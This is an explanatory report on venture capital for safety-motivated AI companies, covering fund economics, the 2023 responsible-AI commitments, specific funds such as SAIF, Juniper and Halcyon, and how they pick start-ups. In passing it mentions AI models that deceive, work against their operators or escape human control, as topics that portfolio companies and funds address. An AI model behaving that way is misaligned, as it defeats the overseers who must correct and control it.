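# Venture capital for safety-motivated AI companies

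## How venture capital works and how ordinary AI investors choose companies

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. The investors expect many of the companies to fail and count on a few to grow large enough to make up for the losses. In the United States, artificial intelligence companies received 82.7% of the venture capital invested through September 2026, the highest share on record according to the industry's trade body, NVCA (2026).

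A small group of funds and foundations in that market say they also invest to reduce the harm AI could do. Some back start-ups that test, monitor, secure or insure AI systems. Others buy shares in the companies that develop the most capable models, hoping for a say in how those companies behave. Here, a *safety-motivated fund* is any investor that names reducing harm from AI as a purpose for investing, whatever return it seeks. An *ordinary AI investor* is a venture fund that invests in AI companies with financial return as its only stated purpose. Apart from a few nonprofits and hybrids, both work through the same kind of fund, and much of the difficulty of investing for safety comes from how such funds make money.

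### How a fund works

A venture fund pools money from limited partners (LPs), who do not manage it. Typical LPs are university endowments, pension funds, foundations and rich families. The general partner (GP) manages the fund and chooses its investments. Each LP commits a sum, and the GP calls for it in pieces as it finds companies to invest in. Once the fund has closed, it takes no new investors and the LPs cannot ask for their money back. According to *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a fund usually lasts ten years, with three years of automatic extensions. By the end, the GP must have turned every holding into cash or tradable shares.

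The GP earns money in two ways. The management fee, commonly about 2% of the committed money each year, comes out of what the LPs put in and pays for salaries and rent regardless of how the investments perform. Carried interest, or carry, is the GP's share of the profits, commonly 20%, so a GP who returns only what the LPs put in earns no carry.

At the earliest stage, the fund often invests through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), paying now and receiving shares when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. A SAFE usually has a cap, the highest valuation at which it converts. In the standard form, $500,000 invested through a SAFE with a $10M cap converts into 5% of the company, measured before the next round's investors buy in. Companies raise later money in priced rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), where one investor, the lead, negotiates the price and the others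 join on the same terms.

In a priced round the fund receives preferred shares. Their main privilege is the liquidation preference, a right to get the investment back before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose a fund pays $10M for 20% of a company. If a buyer then pays $30M for the company, 20% would be only $6M, so the fund claims its $10M instead. If the buyer pays $200M, the fund gives up the preference and takes its 20%, which is $40M.

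Lead investors often get a board seat as well, which gives them a vote on replacing the chief executive or selling the company. Most also want pro rata rights, which let them buy enough of the next round to keep their ownership percentage. GPs therefore hold back part of the fund for follow-on rounds. When Gompers and colleagues asked investors which terms they would negotiate, investors were least willing to give up pro rata rights, followed by liquidation preferences.

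Investors make money only at the exit, when another company buys the start-up or its shares start trading on a stock exchange. The firms in the survey said that 15% of their exits were stock-market listings, 53% were acquisitions and 32% were failures. Several investors added that many of the acquisitions were really failures.

### Why a few companies must pay for the rest

Take an invented fund of $50M. A fee of 2% a year for ten years takes $10M and leaves $40M to invest. (Many real funds lower the fee in later years.) The LPs want three times their money, $150M. They receive the first $50M of whatever the fund earns and 80% of the rest, so the proceeds P have to satisfy

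50 + 0.8 × (P − 50) = 150,

which gives P = $175M, with $25M of it going to the GP as carry. The $40M must grow about 4.4 times. If the fund owns 5% of each company on the day of its sale, the companies must together sell for $175M ÷ 0.05 = $3.5B. Each later round shrinks an early stake, so the GP has to start with more than 5% or keep buying.

| What the LPs receive | GP's carry | Proceeds needed | Company sales needed at 5% ownership | Company sales needed at 20% ownership |
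|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50M (their money back) | none | $50M | $1B | $250M |
| $100M (twice their money) | $12.5M | $112.5M | $2.25B | $562.5M |
| $150M (three times) | $25M | $175M | $3.5B | $875M |

A fund with 5% stakes needs $1B of company sales just to return its LPs' money, while a fund with 20% stakes can triple its LPs' money on less than that. Fund size matters just as much. A $10M fund with the same terms and 5% stakes would need $700M of sales to triple its LPs' money. Tripling is not an unusually high target, since the firms in the survey told their LPs to expect an average of 3.5 times their money after fees, and early-stage firms told theirs to expect 3.8 times.

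Companies contribute unequally to such a total. When Gompers and colleagues asked investors how their past exits had turned out, on average 9% had returned more than ten times the money, 12% between five and ten times, and 19% between one and two times, while 24% had lost money. That leaves 36% between two and five times. The figures are self-reported and not fully consistent, since the same firms called 32% of their exits failures, but they are good enough for a rough calculation. If all cheques are the same size, the top band returns 20 times, and every other band returns its midpoint, the whole portfolio returns about 4.4 times its cost, almost exactly what the $50M fund needs. The top 9% of companies supply two fifths of the money, and the top 21% more than three fifths. Without the top 9%, the fund's proceeds fall to about $103M, and its LPs end up with 1.8 times their money instead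 of three.

Nobody can tell in advance which companies will reach the top band, so a GP wants every company in the portfolio to have some chance of getting there. A useful company with a modest market is therefore a poor venture investment. Suppose the example fund splits its $40M into twenty cheques of $2M, and one goes to a firm that makes an excellent tool for a few dozen customers. If the firm sells for $100M, the founders may be rich, but the fund's 5% stake brings in $5M, two and a half times its cost. The fund would need 35 such sales to reach $175M, and it has only twenty companies, some of which will fail. The founder of such a firm may do better with a loan, a grant, customers' money or a much smaller fund.

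Slow growth also counts against such companies. Money that triples in seven years grows by 17% a year, compared with less than 12% if it takes ten years. A slow and steady company can therefore miss an investor's target return even if it eventually reaches the right size. More than half of the surveyed firms adjusted the return they demanded for the time they expected to wait.

### How investors say they choose

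The survey is the best direct evidence on how ordinary venture investors pick companies. Between November 2015 and March 2016, 885 investors at 681 firms answered it, and the researchers later interviewed 29 investors. The firms managed 63% of US venture money. They were probably more successful than average, since the median respondent placed the firm's previous fund in the top quarter of the industry, though respondents may have overrated their own funds. The answers also predate the current AI boom, and the price and speed of deals have changed since.

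A typical firm looked at about 200 companies a year and invested in four. For each deal it closed, the average firm considered 101 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed ten among the partners, investigated about five in detail and made 1.7 formal offers. Investors' professional networks brought in 31% of deals, other investors referred 20% and companies already in the portfolio referred 8%. The firms sought out 28% themselves, and only 10% came from founders who approached the firm unprompted. The average deal took 83 days and 118 hours of checking (81 hours for early-stage deals), including calls to ten references.

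In choosing companies, 95% of firms called the founding team important, and 47% called it the most important factor. The business model was important to 83%, the product to 74%, the market to 68% and the industry to 31%, but only 37% of firms put one of these four business factors first. Just over half called price important, and almost none put it first. Among healthcare investors, however, 55% put a business factor first and 32% the team, presumably because a patent can keep its value after a founder leaves. Late-stage investors also favored business factors, but only by 42% to 39%.

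The calculations behind these choices were rough. The most common measure, used by 63% of firms, was the multiple of invested capital, meaning money out divided by money in. Firms that used it wanted 5.5 times on average, and early-stage firms wanted 7.5, which allows for the companies that will return nothing. Among early-stage firms, 17% used no financial measure at all, and 44% of all firms said they often decided by gut feeling. Investors reported that only 28% of their companies met their own projections, so relying on rough methods is not unreasonable. When setting a price, 86% considered the likely exit, so most were thinking from the start about how big a company could get and who would buy it.

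The questionnaire offered eight factors for choosing a company, and none concerned the product's effect on people other than its buyers, so the answers don't show how many investors privately weigh such effects. An investor with a purpose beyond return could only have recorded it under "fit" with the fund, which half the firms called important and 14% ranked most important. When asked about their own LPs, 84% of investors thought they cared about the multiple and 81% about the annual rate of return.

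### Ordinary AI investing in 2026

AI has raised the sums in venture capital without changing its logic. By NVCA's count, US companies took in $515.8B of venture money in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. A few deals account for much of it. OpenAI alone raised $122B in one round, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX listed on the stock market in June at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, 0.01% of the company would have covered all that the hypothetical $50M fund has to earn.

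The capital that venture funds raise is just as concentrated. Funds of $500M or more made up 6% of the US funds that closed in those nine months and raised 78.1% of the capital. Only 81 first-time funds closed, with about 4.5% of the capital, which matters to anyone trying to start a new fund with an unusual purpose.

Menlo Ventures (2026), a large California firm, announced $3B of new capital in June, split between a fund for seed and Series A rounds and another for companies at Series B and beyond. At the fees and target of the example, $3B would need $10.5B of proceeds, or $52.5B of company sales even with 20% stakes. Menlo first invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2023, before the company had a product or revenue. It says it did so for commercial reasons, because it saw room for another independent maker of general-purpose models and expected a strong portfolio to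 attract strong founders. It also owns a stake in Goodfire, which builds tools for seeing how AI models work inside, so an ordinary investor can end up owning parts of companies that matter for safety without having set out to.

224 Ventures is an example of a small venture firm. It launched in August with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as a partner. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its early-stage fund had raised about $30M of an $81M target, with the University of Illinois as the main LP. 224 Ventures invests $1M to $5M in start-ups worth less than $100M and does not lead rounds. A $5M investment in a company worth just under $100M buys about 5%, the stake in the worked example. A fund of this kind accepts the price that the lead investor negotiated and usually has no board seat.

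A single round can be ten times the size of such a fund. In October, TypeSafe AI, which builds models that make decisions inside other software, announced a Series A of $870M at a valuation of $7.5B. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, led the round, and TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) adds that Martin Casado is joining the board. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors together bought 11.6% of the company, and its value must reach $22.5B, with no further dilution, for them to triple their money. The evidence in the post is that a third of the Fortune 500, by the company's own count, already use its model.

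### What the manager owes the limited partners

The GP invests other people's money, and the law treats the GP as a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests ahead of their own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives, and must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The interpretation also covers advisers who are exempt from registering with the SEC, as many venture managers are. A fund manager's client is legally the fund itself, though the fund's documents record what its investors agreed to.

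State law also applies. Many US funds are limited partnerships under Delaware law, which by default requires a general partner to act with due care and in the best interest of the partnership and its limited partners, according to the summary of cases in Mondaq's *Duties of Partners in Delaware Partnerships*. The Delaware statute, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, lets the partnership agreement expand, restrict or eliminate these duties, but the agreement cannot remove the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing.

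The GP must pursue the goals the LPs agreed to. If the fund's documents commit the GP to seeking the best financial return, a GP who turns down the better investment because a rival's product seems safer is using the LPs' money for a private aim. That decision is part of the GP's job if the documents name safety as a purpose and state what returns the fund may give up for it. A GP who wants that freedom has to ask for it before the LPs sign.

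## What makes a fund safety-motivated, and which funds say they are

A fund's agreement with its investors is usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely check what the fund has promised to do about safety. They have to judge whether it is safety-motivated from launch posts, websites and interviews. The Auspicious Fund and Macroscopic Ventures both count as safety-motivated, whatever return they seek. According to *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organizations, the Auspicious Fund combines a commitment to financial returns with the aim of a "resilient and beneficial future". Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants as well as investments.

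It is easy for a fund to say that it is motivated by safety, and saying so doesn't show what its manager will do when the safer company is the worse investment. But the statement does help distinguish these funds from others that look similar. If a portfolio company drops its safety product for something more profitable, an investor who holds the company only for return should be pleased, while one who bought the shares to reduce harm has lost a reason for owning them and needs to explain the investment.

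### Investors that resemble safety-motivated funds

Menlo Ventures, an ordinary AI investor, and Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance, both own stakes in Goodfire. AI assurance means products and services that test, monitor, secure, certify or insure AI systems. Menlo's *Investing in Aurascape* shows how an ordinary investor argues for investing in this kind of company. It argues that every large company will need to secure its use of AI, prevent data leaks and comply with the rules, and that Aurascape has the most experienced team in that new market. Aurascape may well make its customers safer, but Menlo's argument is about sales and would apply equally to a company that sold as much without protecting anyone.

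Corporate investors also have their parent company's business in mind. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, would have more to sell if buyers came to expect outside checks on AI. It invests in start-ups through DNV Ventures and has also put money into Juniper's second fund. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* describes a plan to build an AI assurance industry with capital, research and partnerships. In it, DNV claims without citing a source that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because companies cannot trust them to scale safely.

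DNV is better described as a strategic investor, though it also speaks of protecting society as AI enters critical systems and so nearly meets the letter of the definition. The parent's interest limits what it would sensibly back. DNV has little reason to fund a tool that would make outside certification unnecessary, even if that tool prevented more accidents.

The Anthology Fund, a $100M fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic, is a similar case. It backs AI start-ups from seed to Series A, and *Founder Toolkit* includes it because some of them make "trust and safety tooling". Start-ups with no connection to safety are equally eligible, and Anthropic presumably also gains from having more young companies build on its models.

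Grant programs can have the same purpose as a safety-motivated fund, but they buy no shares. The AI Safety Fund, for example, gives grants, while the similarly named Safe AI Fund is a venture fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which pays for independent research, began in October 2023 with more than $10M from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, among them Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers, and a University of Toronto project on how sanctions work among groups of AI agents. Reviewers chose these and others from more than 100 proposals. Because the projects don't have to earn money, the program can pay for findings that are free for anyone to use and have no buyers.

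Some funding falls between a grant and an investment. In early 2026, Seldon Lab, a San Francisco program for new AI security and assurance companies, raised money for a second group of five to ten teams through Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The backer received a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) in Seldon Labs, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Any returns go to the backer's Manifund balance, presumably for future donations.

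### The 2023 commitments on responsible AI

Ordinary investors can also screen companies for "responsible AI". The largest attempt to organize such screening came from Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst. In June 2022, General Catalyst (2022) announced that other investors and technology companies had joined RIL and that it had published a charter for building companies responsibly. RIL turned to AI the following year, and its 2023 overview names a policy analyst from Anthropic alongside founders, investors and a former head of the US patent office.

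The group worked with the US Commerce Department and asked about its priorities before publishing. A senior department official told Axios that voluntary commitments could "serve as a bridge to regulation" (*VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, 2023). Targeting start-ups made sense at the time. President Biden's executive order had just made evaluations mandatory, but only for companies building the most powerful models, so thousands of smaller companies were not covered (InvestmentNews, *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*).

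RIL published the commitments on 14 November 2023, with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the launch in San Francisco. Signatories promised to

- secure support for responsible AI within the company,
- be transparent about how AI systems are built,
- forecast risks and benefits,
- audit and test products for safety,
- keep improving all of this.

A longer protocol explained how to set up a responsible AI team, run tests and consult outsiders. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) counted 35 investors at the launch, including General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lux Capital and Bain Capital. By early 2024 there were over 100 signatories, some of them not venture funds, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*.

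Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers expected signatories to ask start-ups for risk forecasts, testing plans, and evidence of oversight and red-teaming, in which hired testers attack a product to find its weaknesses, but nothing obliged signatories to do so. RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would check whether the other side kept its word. Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners described the commitments as extra "hygiene" in managing investments. That fits a screen, since an investor who uses one still looks for the most profitable companies but asks a few more questions before buying.

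The commitments drew objections from opposite directions. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in Ben's Bites, a newsletter for people who build with AI, reported that critics on X were circulating the signatories as a list of investors to avoid. The article set that aside but still found the definitions vague, the approach to testing limiting and the document short on optimism about technology. A month later, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) accused the industry of neglecting human rights and cited the European Union's AI Act as a reason for investors to change course. The vague wording supports both objections, because a founder can't tell what "forecast AI risks and benefits" will cost, and a human rights group can't tell when an investor has failed to do it.

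Little is public about what the signatories did next. The newsletter archive of Responsible Innovation Labs has only two posts after April 2024, one from December 2024 on what the US election meant for start-ups and one from June 2025 on growth and human flourishing. The lack of posts is weak evidence of failure, because some firms may have added the questions to their routine checks. But the newsletter gives no example of a deal that the commitments changed.

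Another pledge, Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, comes closer to being enforceable. It applies to new investments in which a signatory leads the round, and it allows for writing the commitments into the agreement with the company where appropriate. The lead investor is best placed to do that. Even a binding clause would not make the signatory safety-motivated unless reducing harm was also a reason it chose the company.

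### Funds that name safety as their purpose

Geoff Ralston launched the Safe AI Fund (SAIF) in 2025. He had spent more than a decade at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and was its president until 2022. SAIF invests $100,000 in each company through a SAFE with a $10M cap, which converts into 1% of the company before the next round. Founders also get weekly office hours with Ralston and help with applying to Y Combinator. According to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, Ralston declined to disclose the fund's size, its backers or how many companies it would invest in. According to the investor directory Superscout, SAIF has invested in more than 25 companies, including AgentHub and Archia.

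*Accelerating Safely*, Ralston's launch essay, lists what he wants to fund: information security, tools for spotting disinformation, interpretability (the study of how models work inside), very accurate forecasting, early warning of biological threats, and better negotiation tools for trade and treaties. Some of these address much more than harm from AI. For example, a system that detects a new pathogen protects people whether or not AI helped create it. Ralston told TechCrunch (*Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*) that he had defined safe AI "(very broadly)", and named fully autonomous weapons as something he would not back.

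Early investors who write cheques as small as SAIF's can do well from companies that larger funds would consider failures. If a company sells for $100M and SAIF still holds its full 1%, SAIF receives $1M, ten times its cost. The hypothetical $50M fund, which paid $2M for 5%, would receive only two and a half times its cost from the same sale. However, later funding rounds would shrink SAIF's 1%.

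Juniper Ventures has the narrowest stated focus. DNV describes its first fund, which dates from 2024, as "dedicated exclusively" to AI assurance. But its founders define assurance broadly. *Juniper Ventures*, their mentor page at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists energy, physical networking and computing hardware along with evaluations, audits, security, compliance and insurance. The companies Juniper has backed are much closer to the usual meaning of assurance. The first three from its second fund are Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for sensitive data.

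DNV's announcement doesn't give the size of either Juniper fund. NFX's *Investing Profile* of Juniper co-founder Nick Fitz lists investments of $100,000 to $1.5 million, usually $500,000. According to *Founder Toolkit*, the firm's backers include Reid Hoffman, Eric Ries and Ralston, so Ralston founded one safety-motivated fund and has money in another.

Halcyon combines a nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, with a venture fund, Halcyon Ventures. Its founder, Mike McCormick, was previously a partner at a venture firm managing more than $1B. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes work on AI safety and alignment, biosecurity, and defense against AI-driven cyberattacks, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting the files that contain a trained model. By McCormick's own count, given in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, Halcyon helped founders launch more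 than 20 charities and businesses in two years, which together went on to raise over $300M.

The online profile *Mike Mccormick* dates Halcyon Ventures to 2025 and lists Goodfire, Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs and Musubi as holdings, without separating them from his earlier investments. All six are also among the twelve Juniper companies that Superscout lists. There were evidently few such companies to invest in, and adding up the portfolios of safety-motivated funds would count the same start-ups several times. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* also lists Asymmetric, which raised $4.2M in January 2026 with Ralston among the other investors, but gives no figure for how much the fund itself has raised.

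Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit, began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in 2022, and later took its current name. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruism, put its assets at about $200M in July 2022. EA Forum's newer entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, reports about $30M in grants in 2025 and lists the harms that concern the nonprofit: wars involving advanced AI, misuse of AI by fanatical or malevolent rulers, and mistreatment of AI systems. Macroscopic was an early investor in Anthropic. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the nonprofit says it deploys up to $100M a year in grants and investments combined, across AI, other long-term risks and animal welfare. No published breakdown shows how much of that goes into companies working on AI.

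Some investors treat companies mainly as a source of money. Tallinn's fund Metaplanet backs technology that supports humanity's long-term survival, and its profits go to AI safety nonprofits, according to *Founder Toolkit*. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, also invests in companies to pass the gains on to such nonprofits. Both aim to reduce harm from AI, but a profitable company with no safety product can serve that aim if its profits pay for research. This makes it harder to infer their aims from their portfolios than from Juniper's.

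### Catastrophic risk and broader ideas of beneficial AI

Fund managers who talk about making AI good for people may have very different harms in mind. Macroscopic and Halcyon are concerned with disasters on the scale of wars and pandemics, while others are concerned with privacy, discrimination, or the power of a few companies over everyone's software. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, is in the second group. In November 2022 it announced Mozilla Ventures, a $35M fund for start-ups that share its values, such as privacy, transparency and human dignity. The fund can count as safety-motivated because the definition covers any harm from AI.

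The difference affects which companies a fund wants to back. A tool that detects bias in a bank's lending model is central to a fund concerned with fairness but marginal to one concerned with catastrophe. Lucid Computing, which verifies where computing hardware is located, might interest the second fund more than the first, since governments could use such checks to enforce limits on dangerous AI. The two funds may also disagree about publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because this lets outsiders inspect and adapt the model but also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it.

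Mythos Ventures' stated purpose is broad enough to allow investments with no clear connection to AI safety. Vishal Maini, who had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started the firm in 2023 with $14M from more than four dozen investors, including Metaplanet. It planned to invest $100,000 to $1M at a time, according to Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023). In its launch post, the firm compares advanced AI with nuclear and biological weapons and commits to analyzing risks before it invests. Its first three disclosed holdings were Elicit, a research assistant; Monumental, which builds robots that carve stone; and ValueBase, which estimates property values for a land tax. Better research tools might help people reason about AI, but it is hard to see how stone-carving robots reduce any harm from it, and the firm doesn't claim in the post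 that they do. Its third investment theme, "prosocial technologies", also covers solutions to other social problems.

The venture firm Fifty Years, often called 50Y, came to AI safety from a wider interest. It dates from 2015, and the copy of its site at Fifty Years carries a journalist's summary of its rule that each company must have the potential to make huge profits and to solve a major world problem. Its earlier investments include synthetic biology and satellites, and it led the $9M round in which Mythos backed Elicit. In September 2025 its program for scientists who want to start companies, 5050, published a list of AI safety businesses it would like to fund. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* sets out five:

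- systems for supervising many AI agents at once,
- a platform for interpretability,
- data centers secure enough to keep governments from stealing models,
- a service that lets outside researchers examine a model without copying it,
- tests of how chatbots treat people in distress.

The first four deal mostly with dangers from powerful models, while the last deals with a harm that users may face today. AI safety is one of the firm's several programs. *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*, from ARIA, a UK government research agency that works with 5050, features someone from manufacturing and an Oxford researcher who joined to turn work on groups of AI agents into safety companies.

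*Founder Toolkit* also lists Babuschkin Ventures, which a co-founder of xAI set up to back safety research and start-ups building AI agents, and Lionheart Ventures, which backs "ethical founders" of transformative technology. Babuschkin fits the definition, at least for its backing of safety research. Lionheart doesn't fit on that description alone, because it refers to the founders' ethics rather than to a purpose concerning AI.

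### How large these funds are

The public figures are patchy, and a dash below marks one missing from the accounts cited above. The sizes also measure different things.

| Investor | Started | Known size | Known cheque size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | 2025 | undisclosed | $100,000 |
| Juniper Ventures | 2024 | — | $100,000 to $1.5M |
| Halcyon Ventures | 2025 | — | — |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | about $200M in assets (2022) | — |
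| Mythos Ventures | 2023 | $14M first fund | $100,000 to $1M |
| Fifty Years | 2015 | about $200M under management | — |
| Mozilla Ventures | 2022 | $35M at launch | — |

The figure for Fifty Years comes from a database entry, *Fifty Years*, which also lists a third fund of $90M in 2021. The known fund sizes add up to $449M, about half of what TypeSafe AI raised in a single round and less than a sixth of the $3B that Menlo announced in June. Much of the $449M is not for AI safety, since Fifty Years backs many kinds of science and Macroscopic also funds animal welfare. The total leaves out funds with no public size. Even if SAIF, Juniper, Halcyon, Auspicious, Babuschkin and Lionheart each had $100M, which seems generous for SAIF, the total would be about $1.05B, a third of Menlo's new capital. Metaplanet and Astera could raise it considerably, because rich founders back both.

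Small funds can pay for a company's first year, but they have trouble investing enough to keep their stake once it succeeds. Goodfire raised $150M in February 2026 from investors including Juniper, according to NeuronFeed's *Juniper Ventures*. That round was more than ten times the size of Mythos's first fund. To keep a 1% stake, an early investor would have had to put in $1.5M, the most that Fitz's profile gives for a single investment. Keeping a 5% stake would have taken $7.5M.

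## How safety-motivated funds select companies

A fund that invests $100,000 at a time has to find founders early, often before they have a product and sometimes before they have a company. Safety-motivated funds therefore spend time on research fellowships and start-up programs, where they can watch people work for months. They don't publish how many companies they reject, so evidence of how they choose comes from calls for applicants, lists of problems they want solved, and interviews. These sources also serve as advertising, and they show more about what a fund hopes to see than about what it turns down.

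### Where the founders come from

The MATS fellowship has mentoring streams led by investors. According to MATS, fellows in Juniper's stream get one to two hours of individual mentoring a week and either propose a project or choose from a shortlist of open problems that Juniper has noticed in the market. Juniper looks for machine learning researchers, founding engineers and people from security, and expects some of them to found or join assurance companies. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes Halcyon's stream, which gives fellows complete freedom over their projects. Halcyon asks for rough ideas instead of polished pitches but expects fellows to build something. It also wants help matching the thousands of people in its contact database with jobs at its portfolio companies. SAIF's founder is also a mentor, according to MATS's *Geoff Ralston*.

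Incubators start even earlier, with people who may not have a co-founder. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* offered applicants a chance to try working with people who had complementary skills and similar values, and then to meet donors and investors. Catalyze Impact reports that eleven organizations took part in its London program in the winter of 2024/25. One of them, TamperSec, is developing a box for AI servers that deletes a secret key when it detects physical tampering. TamperSec also had support from def/acc, a program for defensive technologies at the start-up builder Entrepreneur First.

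Seldon Lab invests in the teams it accepts. Its first call for applications, *Build the Future of AI Safety*, offered each company $500,000 to $1M and said reviewers would consider both potential effect on AI safety and commercial viability. According to a machine-written summary, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, the second call offered up to $500,000 and favored highly technical founders, especially former OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Six teams reached the April 2026 demo day, where start-ups pitch to investors.

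The same people appear at several stages. Esben Kran co-founded Seldon and is a partner at Juniper, whose co-founder Nick Fitz advises Seldon. Seldon Lab announced that Ralston was the keynote guest at the demo day. Workshop Labs went through Seldon's first program before Juniper invested in it. Ordinary venture investors also find many companies through people they know, but this network is much smaller. A fund can learn a lot about a founder from colleagues who have worked with the founder for months. But if a founder makes a poor impression in one program, the other investors may already have heard about it, and funds that rely on the same advisers are likely to make the same mistakes.

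### The problems they list

Juniper arranges AI assurance as a technology stack. Energy, hardware and physical networking are at the bottom. Computing, security and audits come next, then the model itself, with its data, tests and interpretability. Tools that monitor or restrict a running model sit above that, followed by authentication and connections between agents. Compliance, insurance and policy are at the top.

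Halcyon groups its list by type of danger. The AI safety section includes interpretability, overseeing systems whose work people cannot easily check, and AI control, which means limiting what a model can do on the assumption that it may work against its operators. The list also includes AI consciousness and moral status. The biosecurity section includes air filtration and ultraviolet light that kills germs, and the cybersecurity section includes using public information to track large computing clusters.

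SAIF's founder instead wrote an essay listing products he would like to see. The last column below combines that essay with the areas that McKay reported. A "yes" means that the fund names the area.

| Area | Juniper | Halcyon | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | yes | yes | yes |
| Security of AI systems | yes | yes | yes |
| Biosecurity | no | yes | yes |
| Compliance tools | yes | no | yes |
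| Insurance | yes | no | no |
| Energy and physical networking | yes | no | no |
| Forecasting and negotiation tools | no | no | yes |
| AI consciousness and moral status | no | yes | no |

The funds use the lists to attract companies, and may also invest in areas they don't list. Halcyon doesn't list insurance, for example, but *Meet Our AI Partners*, a newsletter from Halcyon investor Fifth Era, includes the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) among Halcyon's holdings.

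A list arranged by danger makes it easier to see why a company belongs on it. A founder who applies to Halcyon with a DNA screening product can name the attack it would prevent. A networking product fits Juniper's list too, but its founder still has to explain how better networking makes AI safer. AI developers also need faster networks to train larger models.

Funds can change which problems they prioritize. TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026) reports that SAIF began to focus more on catastrophic risks after its team became "a little less optimistic" about making a difference. SAIF's launch list included negotiation tools for trade, which would be hard to justify under the newer emphasis. A founder who reads only the launch essay may therefore rely on outdated criteria.

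### Exclusions and founders' motives

Funds rarely publish exclusions. The clearest is Ralston's refusal to fund fully autonomous weapons, and All Global News' *Geoff Ralston Launches AI Safety Fund* quotes him as calling the development of bioweapons inherently unsafe. Neither exclusion is likely to rule out many deals for SAIF, since weapons makers have little reason to approach the Safe AI Fund. Companies with a plausible safety product that also helps AI developers move faster are harder to judge, and none of the three lists excludes them.

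Mythos Ventures promises a risk analysis before it invests. This could catch a harmful use that is missing from any list of prohibited uses, but the firm does not say what result would make it refuse to invest. It also screens for "AGI-proof" businesses, its term for companies that much more capable AI would not predictably make obsolete.

Founders' motives matter because start-ups often change their product, and the new product can lack the safety benefit that led a fund to invest. Halcyon lists openness to changing direction among the qualities it wants in fellows. In its fundraising post on Manifund, Seldon names drift away from safety-critical problems as one of the most likely ways its program could fail. If that happened, it would still have competent teams building tools close to AI security, but they would do less to reduce catastrophic risk.

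A founder's reasons for starting the company can therefore help a fund predict what the founder will build next. Ralston told TechCrunch that he wanted start-ups whose "primary objective is safe AI". Seldon looks for "safety-motivated teams", and Mythos wants integrity, among other qualities. Lionheart Ventures prefers ethical founders, which allows for many kinds of products, and its holdings include Anthropic, Lucid Computing and the meditation app Calm.

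Founders who need money know what safety-motivated investors hope to hear, so their past choices are better evidence of their motives than their statements. Spending years on safety research when other work paid more suggests commitment to safety. Experience at a frontier lab shows technical skill, but it is less clear evidence of motive because people join labs for many reasons. A fund that insists on a record in AI safety will miss capable founders from fields such as insurance or hardware security, who may never have met the people who run AI safety fellowships.

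### Safety relevance, capability spillover and commercial promise

Good motives don't settle whether the product is worth backing. Three questions help, and it is important to answer them separately.

*Safety relevance* is how much a company's product would reduce harm from AI if the company succeeded. Assuming success lets an investor judge the idea before estimating its chances. A useful assessment covers the harm, how the product prevents it, and who has to use the product. A tool that would stop a dangerous model from escaping human control has little relevance if developers of such models would never install it.

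*Capability spillover* is the degree to which a safety product also makes AI more powerful or more profitable to build. Better tests of a model's reasoning can help its developers make it more powerful by showing them what to improve. A tool that makes customers trust AI agents can increase sales without changing the models, and those sales help pay for the next generation of models. Founders can sometimes limit spillover. One company in Catalyze's program, founded by the safety researcher Jacques Thibodeau, automates alignment research and planned to share some of its tools only with vetted researchers. It said this was partly because of dual-use risks and partly to protect its lead over competitors.

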